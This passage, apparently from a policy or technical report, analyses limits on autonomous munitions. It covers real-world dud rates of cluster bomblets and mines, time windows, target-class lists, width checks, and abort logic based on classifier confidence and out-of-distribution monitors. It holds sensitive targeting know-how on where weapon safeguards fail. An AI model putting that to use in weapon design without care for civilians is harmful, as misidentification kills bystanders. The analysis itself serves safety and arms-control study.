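| M85 bomblets, Lebanon, 2006 | Under 1 per cent | 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent at three sites | Duds found at each site, divided by 49 bomblets for every shell that had opened normally |
| CBU-105 warheads, Yemen, 2015–16 | Under 1 per cent | No rate, but duds after at least three attacks | Photographs, site visits and witnesses |

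*Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, covers mines scattered by aircraft and artillery in the 1991 Gulf War. Most of these mines are set to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and the US Department of Defense claimed that 1 in 10,000 fails to do so. US forces reported using about 118,000 in the war, so about 12 should have been left. Conventional Munitions Systems, a company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977.

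The 1,977 duds are 1.7 per cent of the mines used in the whole war. If both counts are right, that is a minimum, because any duds in the other sectors and in Iraq would add to it. But the counts conflict for one anti-tank type, of which the company reported 746 duds and the Department said it had fired only 432 mines. Without the artillery mines, 1,046 duds remain from about 117,000 air-dropped Gator mines, or 0.9 per cent, which is still some 90 times the claimed rate.

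The Department of Defense replied that the draft report contained factual inaccuracies and questioned whether the company had identified the mines correctly. According to GAO, the Department offered no data of its own, and its project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and thought the recording thorough and accurate. The company also had no reason to inflate the number, because Kuwait paid it by the area cleared. Some of the Department's experts speculated that US forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported. But at the claimed rate of 1 failure in 10,000, it would take almost 20 million mines to leave 1,977 duds, and US forces had taken 2.2 million to the region.

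The claim rested on Army tests of almost 67,000 self-destructing mines on a proving ground over 14 years, which left no live mine. Taken at face value, that result supports a failure rate below 1 in 20,000. But the Army chose the test conditions, and the mines in Kuwait lay in heat and blowing sand. According to the Army's own field manual, 2 to 5 per cent of scattered mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

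The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In a test of another American mine system, 66 of 564 mines (12 per cent) failed in some way, but only one of the 564 (0.2 per cent) was a hazardous dud, meaning it could still explode. The company in Kuwait counted every dud it found, and nobody tested how many could still go off. Its staff believed that Gator mines had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, although their batteries should have been dead within 120 days.

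The M85 is an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams, and an artillery shell scatters 49 of them. Each should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a burning delay should set it off 15 seconds after it arms. Many governments regarded it as the best of its kind, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent. Norwegian tests found an average just above 1 per cent, according to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines.

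King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, studied sites in southern Lebanon a year after the war between Israel and Hezbollah. Clearance teams searched the surface and the soil beneath it. The researchers used the empty shell bodies and tail parts on the ground to work out how many shells had opened over each site. At the three sites with firm results, they counted 42 duds from about eight shells.

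The sample is small, and it is skewed because clearance teams reported only places where they had found unexploded bomblets, so strikes that left none were not counted. But these flaws cannot explain the whole gap. If 1 per cent of bomblets failed, independently of one another, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. One of the eight shells left exactly six, and the others averaged about five. The study also excluded shells that had opened too low or hit the ground intact. Including them would have raised the failure rate at one site from 12 to 25 per cent.

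King and colleagues also explain why the self-destruct mechanism helped so little. The delay starts burning only when the bomblet arms, and it fires the same detonator as the impact fuze. If a collision in the air or a bent part stops the bomblet from arming, neither mechanism works. Failure to arm is the term C in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, a cause of failure that defeats both parts. Suppose the impact fuze fails 1 time in 10 and the delay 1 time in 20. If the failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 200, and the bomblet would meet a 1 per cent standard. But if 1 bomblet in 10 never arms, at least 1 in 10 is a dud, however reliable the delay is. Tests on hard ground don't reveal this problem, because the impact fuze nearly always works there and the delay is hardly tested.

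In April 2007, eight months after the war, a woman in the village of Aynata disturbed a buried M85 while gardening, and it killed her. King and colleagues reject the term "non-hazardous dud", because rough handling can arm an unarmed bomblet and then set it off.

Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study in 2025, after Lithuania had left the cluster munitions convention, arguing in part that self-destruct mechanisms had improved. The charity's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) maintains that no newer submunition changes the study's main conclusions. The charity campaigns against these weapons, but a manufacturer could challenge its claim by publishing failure counts from combat.

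**Yemen.** The CBU-105 has the electronic mechanisms that the M85 lacks. In a data sheet quoted by Truthout, its maker, Textron, advertised two self-destruct modes and a timer that makes any unexploded warhead harmless soon after delivery. The US government said fewer than 1 warhead in 100 fails and exported the bomb to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on that basis.

Human Rights Watch found evidence that canisters had reached the ground with warheads still attached. After an attack on a fort at Sanhan in May 2015, a guard counted at least 20 unexploded warheads, and a photographer later counted at least 11 canisters, which would have held 44. Twenty out of 44 is 45 per cent, but nobody searched the whole site, and any missed canisters would lower the figure. At a cement factory in February 2016, three canisters still had a total of eight warheads attached. That would fit a 1 per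 cent failure rate only if aircraft had dropped about 20 bombs there, or if whole canisters tend to fail together, which the rate for single warheads does not show.

Human Rights Watch chairs the coalition that campaigns for the ban, and it examined attacks that had left remnants. Its evidence is too limited to establish a failure rate, but it is enough to cast doubt on the claimed rate.

The American export rule limits unexploded warheads to 1 per cent "after arming". A warhead that never leaves its canister may never arm, so a bomb could satisfy the rule and still leave dozens of explosive charges on a road. Mines that never activate fall outside the 1996 thresholds for the same reason.

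### The clock and the four conditions

A time window meets three of the four conditions well. Elapsed time is easy to measure, and an ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a tenth of a second in half an hour. The clock doesn't depend on the classifier, the camera or the navigation system, if it counts down from launch and doesn't take its time from a satellite signal that an enemy could fake. A countdown also prevents an operator from mistakenly entering local time into a weapon that expects universal time.

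The clock can detect that the deadline has passed, but not that the information has gone out of date. If a bus turns on to the road three minutes after the scouts leave, a ten-minute window is no help.

To rule out a bypass, the clock must be able to stop the munition from diving, whatever the classifier or guidance software outputs. Any dive must also end before the window closes, so if a dive takes ten seconds, the last one must start at least ten seconds before closing. The most likely bypass is a radio message that extends the window. An operator may send one because the munition has found nothing yet, and an enemy could forge one. A safe rule follows from Wan and colleagues' theorem, under which unverified information may only shorten the list of permitted actions. A message could end the window early, but only a verified new observation of the area could extend it.

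The munition does not meet the condition of having a safe fallback. When its time window closes, it is still in the air with fuel and a live warhead, whereas a mine has to destroy or deactivate itself where it lies.

The munition could fly back and land, if it was built to do so and can determine its position. It could explode at altitude, which scatters fragments over whoever is below. It could dive into a field and explode there, but it has no reliable way to check that the field is empty. Or it could make its warhead safe and crash, leaving explosive that somebody may find. Each option needs a mechanism to work at the end of the flight, after the munition may have suffered damage, cold or jamming.

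Fallbacks in aviation are rarely used, but this one would be used on every flight that finds no target. In the earlier examples of a 1 km² circle around a reported tank, with no arrivals during the window, the tank is inside 47 per cent of the time and the classifier recognises it 9 times in 10. Of 1,000 flights, about 420 hit a tank, about 30 hit a civilian vehicle, and about 550 reach the deadline with the warhead unused. If disposal failed as often as the M85 did in Lebanon, about 55 live warheads would be left on the ground, more than the roughly 30 wrong attacks. At a 1 per cent failure rate, there would be five or six.

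Tighter limits on area and time lead to more duds, because more flights end without an attack. Comparing duds with wrong attacks is imperfect, since a dud hurts somebody only if they disturb it, and one large warhead in a field is easier to find than a bomblet. Norwegian People's Aid points out that, with the same 10 per cent failure rate, 500 missiles with one warhead each leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles with 950 submunitions each leave 47,500.

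A single munition with its own battery and electronics should be easier to make reliable than a 300-gram bomblet that arms itself by spinning, but people made similar arguments for the M85 and the CBU-105. Counting the munitions recovered after real use would settle the question. The designer would want the self-destruct mechanism to have its own detonator and power supply, so that a munition that fails to arm for an attack can still destroy itself.

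### When a short window hurts

A short window can also press an operator to launch on weaker information. Suppose an attack must take place within 15 minutes of the last observation, and the flight takes ten. The operator then has less than five minutes to decide, including any time spent checking whether the vehicle is really a tank or whether anyone lives in the farmhouse beside the road. With an hour's window, the operator could ask the scouts to look again. Similarly, under Kish and colleagues' "go for broke" schedule, the munition's software lowers its threshold as time runs out.

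Short time windows can also increase the risk of a wrong trigger, because an army that misses the tank in a ten-minute window may send another munition. In the 1 km² area with two parked vehicles and one arrival every two minutes, a single 30-minute flight examines 17 civilian vehicles on average. Three ten-minute flights examine 21, because each flight examines the two parked vehicles again. The chance of a wrong trigger rises from 29 to 34 per cent, assuming that no flight finds a tank. Three short windows are safer than one long one only if somebody checks the area before each launch and cancels it if a bus has arrived.

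The strength of the pressure depends partly on the munition's price. If a munition destroys itself when it finds nothing, the operator has a reason to wait for a good sighting before launching an expensive one, but can launch a cheap one speculatively at little cost. The evidence from Kuwait, Lebanon and Yemen concerns fuzes, so it doesn't test this argument.

The objection is weaker if a new observation can restart the window. An operator who needs another ten minutes to check can then take them, as long as the scouts or a drone look again before the launch. The pressure remains when nobody can look again, for instance because the scouts have had to withdraw. The operator then has to launch on the one sighting or let the tank go.

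## Target-class restrictions

The munition enforces its engagement area with a position estimate and its time window with a clock, without having to identify the vehicle ahead. But the third limit, the list of tanks and tracked troop carriers it may attack, protects a farmer's tractor only if the munition can reliably distinguish the tractor from the listed vehicles.

### Two meanings of "attack only tanks"

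In one design, the target class is a learned label. The classifier labels each object and software compares the label with the list. The munition flies on if the label is "truck" and may dive if it is "tank". In another design, the class also depends on a physical trait, such as the object's width, speed or radio emissions. A separate sensor measures the trait, and the munition may dive only if the measurement fits a tank.

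Suppose the classifier labels a tractor as a tank. In the first design, the comparison software receives "tank", finds it on the list and permits the dive. Engineers could prove that the software has no fault, but it fails the independence condition because all its information about the object comes from the classifier it is supposed to contain. If the classifier labels 2 tractors in 100 as tanks, the list blocks neither. In the second design, a scanner measures the tractor as two metres wide and blocks the dive, whatever the label.

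The learned-label restriction resembles an older, more reliable one. According to CNAS, American weapons that search for their own targets attack only targets in an approved library. Engineers can inspect the signatures in that library, but the munition's list contains only label names, and nobody knows which images produce each label without testing.

### Target profiles

In a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes, Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. For a common type of anti-personnel mine, the profile is a weight of more than 10 kg on the sensor, while for an anti-vehicle mine it might be more than 150 kg.

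A target profile never exactly matches what the user intends to hit. An anti-vehicle mine meant for military vehicles but triggered by any weight over 150 kg will also detonate under a tractor. Article 36 argues that commanders need to understand everything that fits a profile, including unintended targets. Anyone can do this for a mine by listing heavy objects, but it may be impossible for a learned classifier, because the objects it mistakes for tanks need not look like tanks to a person.

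The paper also describes a bad way to test. Testers could try a seeker that recognises vehicles by engine heat on armoured vehicles alone, see it detect them all, and tell the commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles, when it would also attack buses. The label "tank" can mislead a commander in the same way, because it describes what the developers wanted the classifier to find.

Article 36, which campaigns for new rules, suggests forbidding such weapons wherever civilian and military objects that fit the target profile are mixed together, or else requiring users to keep civilians out. Applied strictly, this would keep the munition off any road with traffic, since its profile almost certainly includes some civilian vehicles.

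### What a shorter list buys

A list of permitted target classes can still prevent many wrong-target attacks when a classifier assigns the labels, because a mislabelled object is attacked only if the wrong label is on the list. Suppose the munition's 10 km² engagement area contains 20 civilian vehicles, and tests have shown how often the classifier gives each type a military label.

| Civilian vehicle | Number in the area | Labelled "tank" (per cent) | Labelled "tracked carrier" (per cent) | Labelled "military truck" (per cent) |
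|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Lorry | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Tracked excavator | 2 | 5 | 10.5 | 5 |
| Average number of wrong labels | | 0.14 | 0.26 | 1.44 |

The same classifier produces more or fewer wrong triggers depending on which target classes the operator allows. With tanks and tracked carriers on the list, the average number of wrong triggers is 0.4 and the chance of at least one is 33 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. Adding military trucks raises the average to 1.84 and the chance to 84 per cent, mostly because civilian lorries look much like army ones. Allowing only tanks lowers the chance to 13 per cent.

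The operator can choose target classes with few civilian look-alikes. The CAPTOR mine, which attacked only submarines in deep water, is an extreme case. A short list of classes makes the munition less useful militarily, because it will fly past enemy trucks and troop carriers that it could lawfully attack.

Designers should shorten the list of permitted target classes without removing labels from the classifier. If they remove the label "truck", the classifier may have to give trucks one of the remaining labels, and some would be classified as tanks. Keeping the label lets the classifier assign trucks to a class that the weapon isn't permitted to engage.

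Even a very short list of permitted target classes does not stop an attack on a truck that the classifier has labelled as a tank. In the table, these errors and the similar ones for cars and excavators add up to 0.14, and only an empty list would remove them. This figure depends on the test results, which may not hold in unfamiliar terrain.

### Measuring the object separately

Suppose the munition also carries a laser scanner that measures the width of whatever it is about to hit, and a simple rule blocks any dive on an object less than 3 metres wide. This would block dives on cars and on ordinary lorries, since European regulations limit lorries to about 2.6 metres. It would allow dives on most tanks, but also on one of the two excavators, which is 3.2 metres wide.

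With tanks and tracked carriers on the list, the average number of wrong triggers falls from 0.4 to 0.155, and the chance of at least one falls from 33 to 14 per cent. The benefit is greater when the classifier is much worse than its tests suggested. If it labelled every vehicle as a tank, the munition could dive on any of the 20 civilian vehicles without the scanner, but only on the large excavator with it. In a 1 km² area where the only civilian vehicles are two cars, neither would be at risk, however bad the classifier was, as long as the scanner worked. Like the gate in Wan and colleagues' theorem, the width rule holds for any component.

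The rule also blocks some legitimate attacks. A tank half hidden behind a wall may measure 2 metres across, and some tracked troop carriers are less than 3 metres wide, so the operator would have to lower the threshold or forgo those targets.

How much a physical check is worth depends mainly on what else shares the trait.

| Trait | What measures it | What else has it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmits like an air-defence radar | Radio receiver | Few civilian devices, but also friendly radars of the same model |
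| Is more than 3 metres wide | Laser scanner | Combine harvesters, large excavators, wide loads |
| Is a ship at sea | Radar and a map | Merchant ships, ferries, fishing boats |
| Is on course to hit the vehicle under protection | Radar | Very little except incoming munitions |

The third trait distinguishes ships from everything on land, but not warships from merchant ships such as the Jagvivek, which a Harpoon hit in 1988. The last trait is the strongest. The ICRC describes Trophy, a system on armoured vehicles that fires small metal balls at an incoming rocket or missile if its computer calculates that the object will hit the vehicle. Because this calculation detects the danger directly, the system doesn't have to identify the type of rocket. No comparable measurement exists for a parked tank, which poses no measurable danger to a munition overhead.

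### Monitors with their own perception

Researchers on self-driving cars have studied in more depth what a separate perception channel can check. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, work with cars whose learned software detects obstacles and steers. A monitor runs beside it, with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that groups neighbouring laser returns into objects. Engineers can prove that this algorithm finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

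kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 metres for b, the monitor would be certain to find an obstacle half a metre tall at 30 metres, and one 0.7 metres tall at 50 metres. From this the engineers calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned software misses an obstacle below that speed, the monitor brakes.

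The monitor checks that an obstacle exists without classifying it. That is enough for a car, which should avoid hitting anything. A weapon has to hit something, so its monitor must address the harder problem of identifying the object. Measuring the object's width solves part of that problem.

A monitor that brakes for every nearby object also stops the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the monitor use one output of the learned software, the position of the lane markings, so that it brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane. Safety standards normally forbid a monitor to rely on unproven software. The paper argues that it is acceptable under certain conditions:

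- The borrowed output must be independent of the obstacle detection that the monitor guards, meaning that neither feeds into the other.
- The monitor may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detection, because one fault there could mislead the detector and the monitor together. Fenn and colleagues warn about shared pre-processing for the same reason.
- The lane markings must be correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, since a car that can't find its lane is dangerous with or without the monitor.

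They also assume that the sensors never fail and that obstacles stand still, although the guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away.

In simulated tests, the learned software was made to miss an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unmonitored car crashed in all ten runs, and the cars with monitors stopped every time. When it was in the next lane, the car finished 1 run in 10 with the older monitor and 7 in 10 with the monitor that accounted for lanes. These were small tests in daylight, without traffic. They confirm that the design behaves as the proof predicts, but they don't show how often the assumptions hold on a real road.

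The assumption about lanes is the most doubtful. In these tests, one learned model produces both the lane markings and the obstacles from the same camera and laser data, so glare could plausibly corrupt both. Suppose both are wrong, a lane fault causes an accident half the time, a missed obstacle does so half the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane fault misleads the lane-aware monitor half the time. By the paper's formula, the chance of an accident is then 75 per cent without a monitor, 62.5 per cent with the lane-aware monitor and 50 per cent with the older one. Using the model's lane output makes the car more useful but reduces the monitor's protection.

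Under the independence rule, the munition's scanner should measure whatever lies at the predicted point of impact, which it can calculate from the flight path. The classifier draws a box around each vehicle it detects. If the scanner instead measured whatever is inside that box, a box drawn around two cars parked side by side could come out about 4 metres wide, and the munition would be free to dive.

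The argument about brakes doesn't justify using a learned output, such as a road detector, to skip the width check for vehicles far from any road, because being unable to recognise roads doesn't make a munition dangerous. Under Wan and colleagues' rule, the road detector could block an attack but never permit one, which is safer for an uncertified classifier.

### A physical class that was too broad

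On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. The Patriot, which did not use a learned classifier, had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of its measured flight path and because it did not answer an identification signal.

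The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. The criteria in the Patriot's computer were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base. It was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, so a normal approach to the base could fall within the target profile. The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat in Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could meet the criteria.

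A ground battery identifies friendly aircraft by sending a coded signal, which their transponders answer automatically. The Board found that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the attack, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault unknown to the crew, probably a loss of power. The battery couldn't send the unencrypted signal because nobody had loaded the codes for it, though a transponder without power would presumably not have answered that signal either. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

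A person made the final decision, but this was little protection because the crew had about a minute to decide and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew also had less information about the aircraft around them because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

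The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder's failure and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed the rules themselves, the classification criteria and the crew's training among the causes.

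The Patriot's designers had a reason for broad criteria, since a battery that fails to recognise a missile may be destroyed by it. Munition designers face a milder version of the same pressure, but a width threshold low enough to admit every armoured vehicle in the world will also admit more farm and building machines. The Board's remedy was to fit the criteria to the weapons the enemy actually has. This would work for the munition too, but it requires someone to know which vehicles the enemy drives and to update the limits when that changes.

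### Brimstone and the school bus

Britain's Brimstone missile could limit its attacks by area and target class, but for a time the RAF still could not use it. It entered service in 2005 as an anti-tank missile for fast jets. In *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a squadron weapons leader describes how the crew entered the target's position, the distances at which the missile should start and stop searching, and the point at which it should destroy itself. A radar seeker then detected and classified objects in the search area. Mulholland says the missile worked against armoured personnel carriers, air-defence units, self-propelled guns and main battle tanks. CSIS, a US think tank, describes a mode in which the missile searched a set area for vehicles that the aircrew could not see.

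In the RAF's 2005 trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit, but that rate doesn't measure how often the seeker would mistake a bus for a tank.

The RAF later needed Brimstone for Iraq and Afghanistan. Britain had conceived the missile for use against massed armour but was now fighting insurgents, and FlightGlobal's 2008 report on the planned upgrade said the radar seeker and fire-and-forget design were a problem for military planners. FlightGlobal reported in 2011 that the original seeker had been incompatible with the rules of engagement. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on radar. The rules required a person to watch the attack until impact.

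The upgrade added a laser seeker, so a person could mark the target with a laser and the missile would home in on the reflection. The upgraded missile was first used in combat in Afghanistan, in 2008 according to FlightGlobal or in June 2009 according to CSIS.

The radar was no worse in Afghanistan than before, but the new enemy drove the same kinds of vehicle as everyone else. A class restriction therefore depends on the enemy using distinctive equipment. An army that learns which vehicles a munition ignores can avoid being targeted by it by switching to them.

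In September 2011 the RAF used the autonomous mode in combat for the first time, against a concentration of armoured vehicles that NATO had found near Sebha, Libya. Tornados fired about two dozen missiles, each of which used its radar to find its own target, and observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. CSIS's record, which draws on British government sources, lists no reported collateral damage. The attack fits the case for limits, because its planners knew where the vehicles were and the vehicles were of a distinctive kind. But it was a single attack, reported by the side that carried it out. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) shows that the manufacturer still offers the fire-and-forget mode alongside two laser-guided ones.

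The manufacturer's success rate of more than 98 per cent for the upgraded missile in Afghanistan and Libya is weak evidence about the classifier. Before the attack near Sebha, crews fired the missiles one at a time with laser guidance, so a person chose each target.

People guiding weapons make mistakes too. According to an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that CNAS cites, mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and people made most of those mistakes. The analysis doesn't compare people with seekers, so it can't show which would have made fewer mistakes. The fictional munition can't use the laser solution anyway, because nobody can guide it once jamming has cut the radio link.

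### Class and status

So far the danger has been that the munition attacks the wrong kind of object. It can also attack the right kind when nobody should attack it. A tank's class stays the same throughout its life, while its status, meaning whether it is a lawful and useful target at that moment, can change in seconds. Four cases are fairly common in war:

- The crew has given up. The law protects people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.
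- Someone has already destroyed the tank, and it is a wreck, perhaps with villagers around it salvaging metal.
- The munition's own side has captured the tank and is now driving it.
- The vehicle is carrying wounded. Several armies use ambulance versions of tracked troop carriers, and the main visible difference may be a painted red cross.

Each of these attacks would be on the kind of object the operator meant to hit, so none would count as a wrong-target attack or appear in a misidentification rate. A weapon with a perfect classifier would still make them all. The width check wouldn't prevent them, because a surrendered tank is as wide as any other.

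Wrecks alone could outnumber real targets after a battle. If an area holds one working tank and five wrecks, and the classifier recognises each of them equally well, five out of six dives will hit a wreck. A heat sensor could help, because an engine that has run recently is hot. But a fresh wreck may still be burning, and a tank waiting in ambush with its engine off may be as cold as an old wreck. A surrendering crew might open the hatches, turn the gun to the rear or wave something white, but each of these can also happen for other reasons.

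One response is to give the munition a second profile, of things it must not attack, so that it dives on a tracked carrier unless it detects a red cross. Article 36 raises several objections. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but such a profile makes civilians responsible for marking themselves. Mud or poor light can hide a cross. If fighters learn that a red cross stops the weapon, they may paint it on ammunition vehicles, which would endanger real ambulances. Commanders may also rely on the profile and launch where they otherwise would not.

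Most of these objections concern how people would use the second profile. Because it can only block attacks, it satisfies Wan and colleagues' condition, and adding it would not make a munition attack an ambulance that it would otherwise have spared. The harm comes from relying on it when planning an attack. Article 36 suggests a rule that commanders judging the risk to civilians must not assume the weapon will recognise and avoid them. Under that rule, the planner would calculate the risk as if the profile did not exist.

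Lawyers disagree about whether a class of objects can count as a specific target, but the problem of status arises either way.

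## Abort logic

Abort logic is the only limit that can act on a misidentification. Suppose a tractor is inside the engagement area, is found before the deadline, and is wide enough to pass the laser scanner's size check. If the classifier labels it as a tank, none of the other limits stops the weapon's dive.

### What can trigger an abort

Some abort triggers depend on information that doesn't come from the classifier, such as the munition's position. Others depend on signs that the classifier may be wrong about the object ahead.

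| Trigger | What it relies on | Can it stop a dive on a mislabelled tractor inside the area? |
|---|---|---|
| Munition about to leave the area | Position | No |
| Time window closed | Clock | No |
| Navigation lost | Comparison of position sources | No |
| Operator's recall | Radio link and a person watching | Only if the person notices in time |
| Low score | The classifier's own output | Sometimes |
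| Image unlike the training data | A separate detector, often learned | Sometimes |

Abort triggers based on position, time and navigation work however bad the classifier is, but they don't protect a tractor that it mistakes for a target, because the mistake doesn't change anything they measure. Aborting on a low classifier score or an unfamiliar image might protect the tractor, but both signals usually come from learned software, which is as hard to certify as the classifier.

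Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status whenever its uncertainty exceeds set bounds, so that the rest of the machine can react. This requires a reliable measure of uncertainty.

### Scores, calibration and abstention

A typical classifier computes a raw number for each class, rescales these numbers to add up to 1, and uses the largest as its confidence score. Unless its developers have added a class for unknown objects, it assigns every object to one of its known classes. A combine harvester can therefore be labelled "tank", with high confidence if the raw number for "tank" is far above the others.

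The simplest abort rule breaks off the attack when the classifier's score for "tank" is below a threshold. Researchers call this abstention or the reject option. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a commander considers a wrong attack 50 times as bad as a missed tank, the munition should attack only when the probability of a tank is above about 98 per cent.

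That rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match its success rate. About 60 per cent of the labels with a score of 0.6 should be correct, as *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) explains. Engineers can check this on test images and rescale the scores if they are too high.

But calibration depends on the mix of objects. Suppose the test set held equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, and labels with a score of 0.95 were right 95 per cent of the time. A tank is then 19 times as likely as a civilian vehicle to get that score. In the 10 km² engagement area, with one tank and 20 civilian vehicles, the odds that an object with that score is a tank are 19 to 20, or 49 per cent. A planner who knows the mix can correct for this.

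Vehicle types missing from the training data are harder to correct for. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) trained a network on only some of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of mostly military vehicles. The scores for known and unknown vehicles could overlap so much that no threshold separated them well. According to the paper, a detector that works against one set of unknown vehicles may also fail against another.

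Statistical guarantees for abstention exist, but they need a lot of data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested 315 abstention rules, trying to certify that the error rate on the images each rule accepted was below a target. One approach, which combined the top score, the spread of the scores and the distance from the training images, could not certify a 5 per cent error rate with 250 calibration images. When many rules are tried, each must pass a stricter test because some will look good by luck. With a standard correction for 315 rules and 95 per cent confidence overall, a rule could make at most one mistake on 250 accepted images to be certified at 5 per cent. The experiments used only images from the same source as the training data, so they provide no guarantee for a new location.

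A threshold can also work under one change of conditions and fail under another. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a medical study, tested a rule that abstains when a person's cell measurements differ too much from the training data. In a group measured with a different panel, the rule kept about 60 per cent of the people the classifier got right and only about 20 per cent of those it got wrong. In a group whose data had shifted over time, it kept more than 95 per cent of both, although the classifier got about 16 per cent of the group wrong.

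### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another kind of trigger, called out-of-distribution detection, measures how much an image differs from the training data. Researchers usually set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, describes this share as one of the field's standard measures. For a munition whose training data included no harvesters, it would be the share of harvesters that the detector fails to flag.

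In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested many detectors on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs. They then repeated the test with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, applied to both the familiar and unfamiliar images.

| Detector | Unfamiliar images accepted, clean (per cent) | Unfamiliar images accepted, corrupted (per cent) |
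|---|---|---|
| The classifier's top score | 45 | 72 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 85 | 96 |
| Comparison with training statistics (ViM) | 57 | 97 |
| Lee and colleagues' own method | 16 | 19 |

Corruption such as fog moves every image away from the training data, so a detector that measures that distance can confuse a tank in fog with a harvester in sunshine. Under corruption, the detector ViM rated a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one only 30 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

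Lee and colleagues avoid much of this problem by updating their detector as images arrive. The detector keeps one running average for images it classes as familiar and another for the rest, and scores each new image by which average is nearer. It did less well on CIFAR-100, a public set of small photographs, where it accepted 33 per cent of clean unfamiliar images and 53 per cent of corrupted ones.

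In the main tests, half the images in every batch were unfamiliar, but a munition might meet only two unfamiliar vehicles in an hour. The method can become unstable when either familiar or unfamiliar images are rare, although the paper reports that it still works with 1 unfamiliar image in 100 if it starts well. A detector that changes in flight also differs somewhat from the one testers approved.

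*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a harder test, again on public images, that altered the appearance of the familiar objects but not the unfamiliar ones. This is like comparing a snow-covered tank with a clean harvester. Existing detectors accepted between 79 and 98 per cent of the unfamiliar images as familiar, and the best version of the paper's method accepted 56 per cent.

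These percentages come from photographs of everyday objects, not from weapons, but they suggest the possible benefit. Suppose the munition's detector did as well as the plain top score in the table, and the classifier had never been trained on excavators. In the 10 km² area with 18 cars and two excavators, the chance of a wrong trigger would fall from 33 per cent to 20 per cent in clear conditions and to 27 per cent in bad ones. The munition would also abort 5 per cent of its attacks on genuine targets.

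### How well monitors pick out the errors

A detector of unfamiliar images can work perfectly and still miss errors, because a classifier gets some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore counted the errors that monitors caught. They used a learned model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing, and added three monitors:

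- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a standard landing approach.
- The input monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and amount of edges, and rejects values that were rare in training.
- The model monitor compares the model's internal signals with those it produced on training images it got right.

On 2,212 synthetic images of civilian runways, the model made an error on 20.2 per cent.

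| Monitor | Images rejected (per cent) | Errors caught (per cent) | Error rate among accepted images (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 20.5 | 23 | 19.6 |
| Input | 19.1 | 20 | 19.9 |
| Model | 10.6 | 20 | 18.1 |
| All three | 40.8 | 48 | 17.7 |

A monitor that rejected a given share of images at random would catch about the same share of the errors. The operating-conditions and input monitors did barely better than that, while the model monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would. Using all three caught nearly half the errors but also rejected about two in five of the images the model had classified correctly.

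The input monitor looked much better on images the researchers had corrupted. It missed no errors in six of the 15 corrupted sets, but it rejected practically every image in those six. With moderate frosted blur, it rejected 19 per cent of the images and caught 16 per cent of the errors, which is worse than chance.

Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the model monitor caught only 6 per cent of those errors. This is what one would expect from the independence condition, since the monitor relies on signals from the model it is checking.

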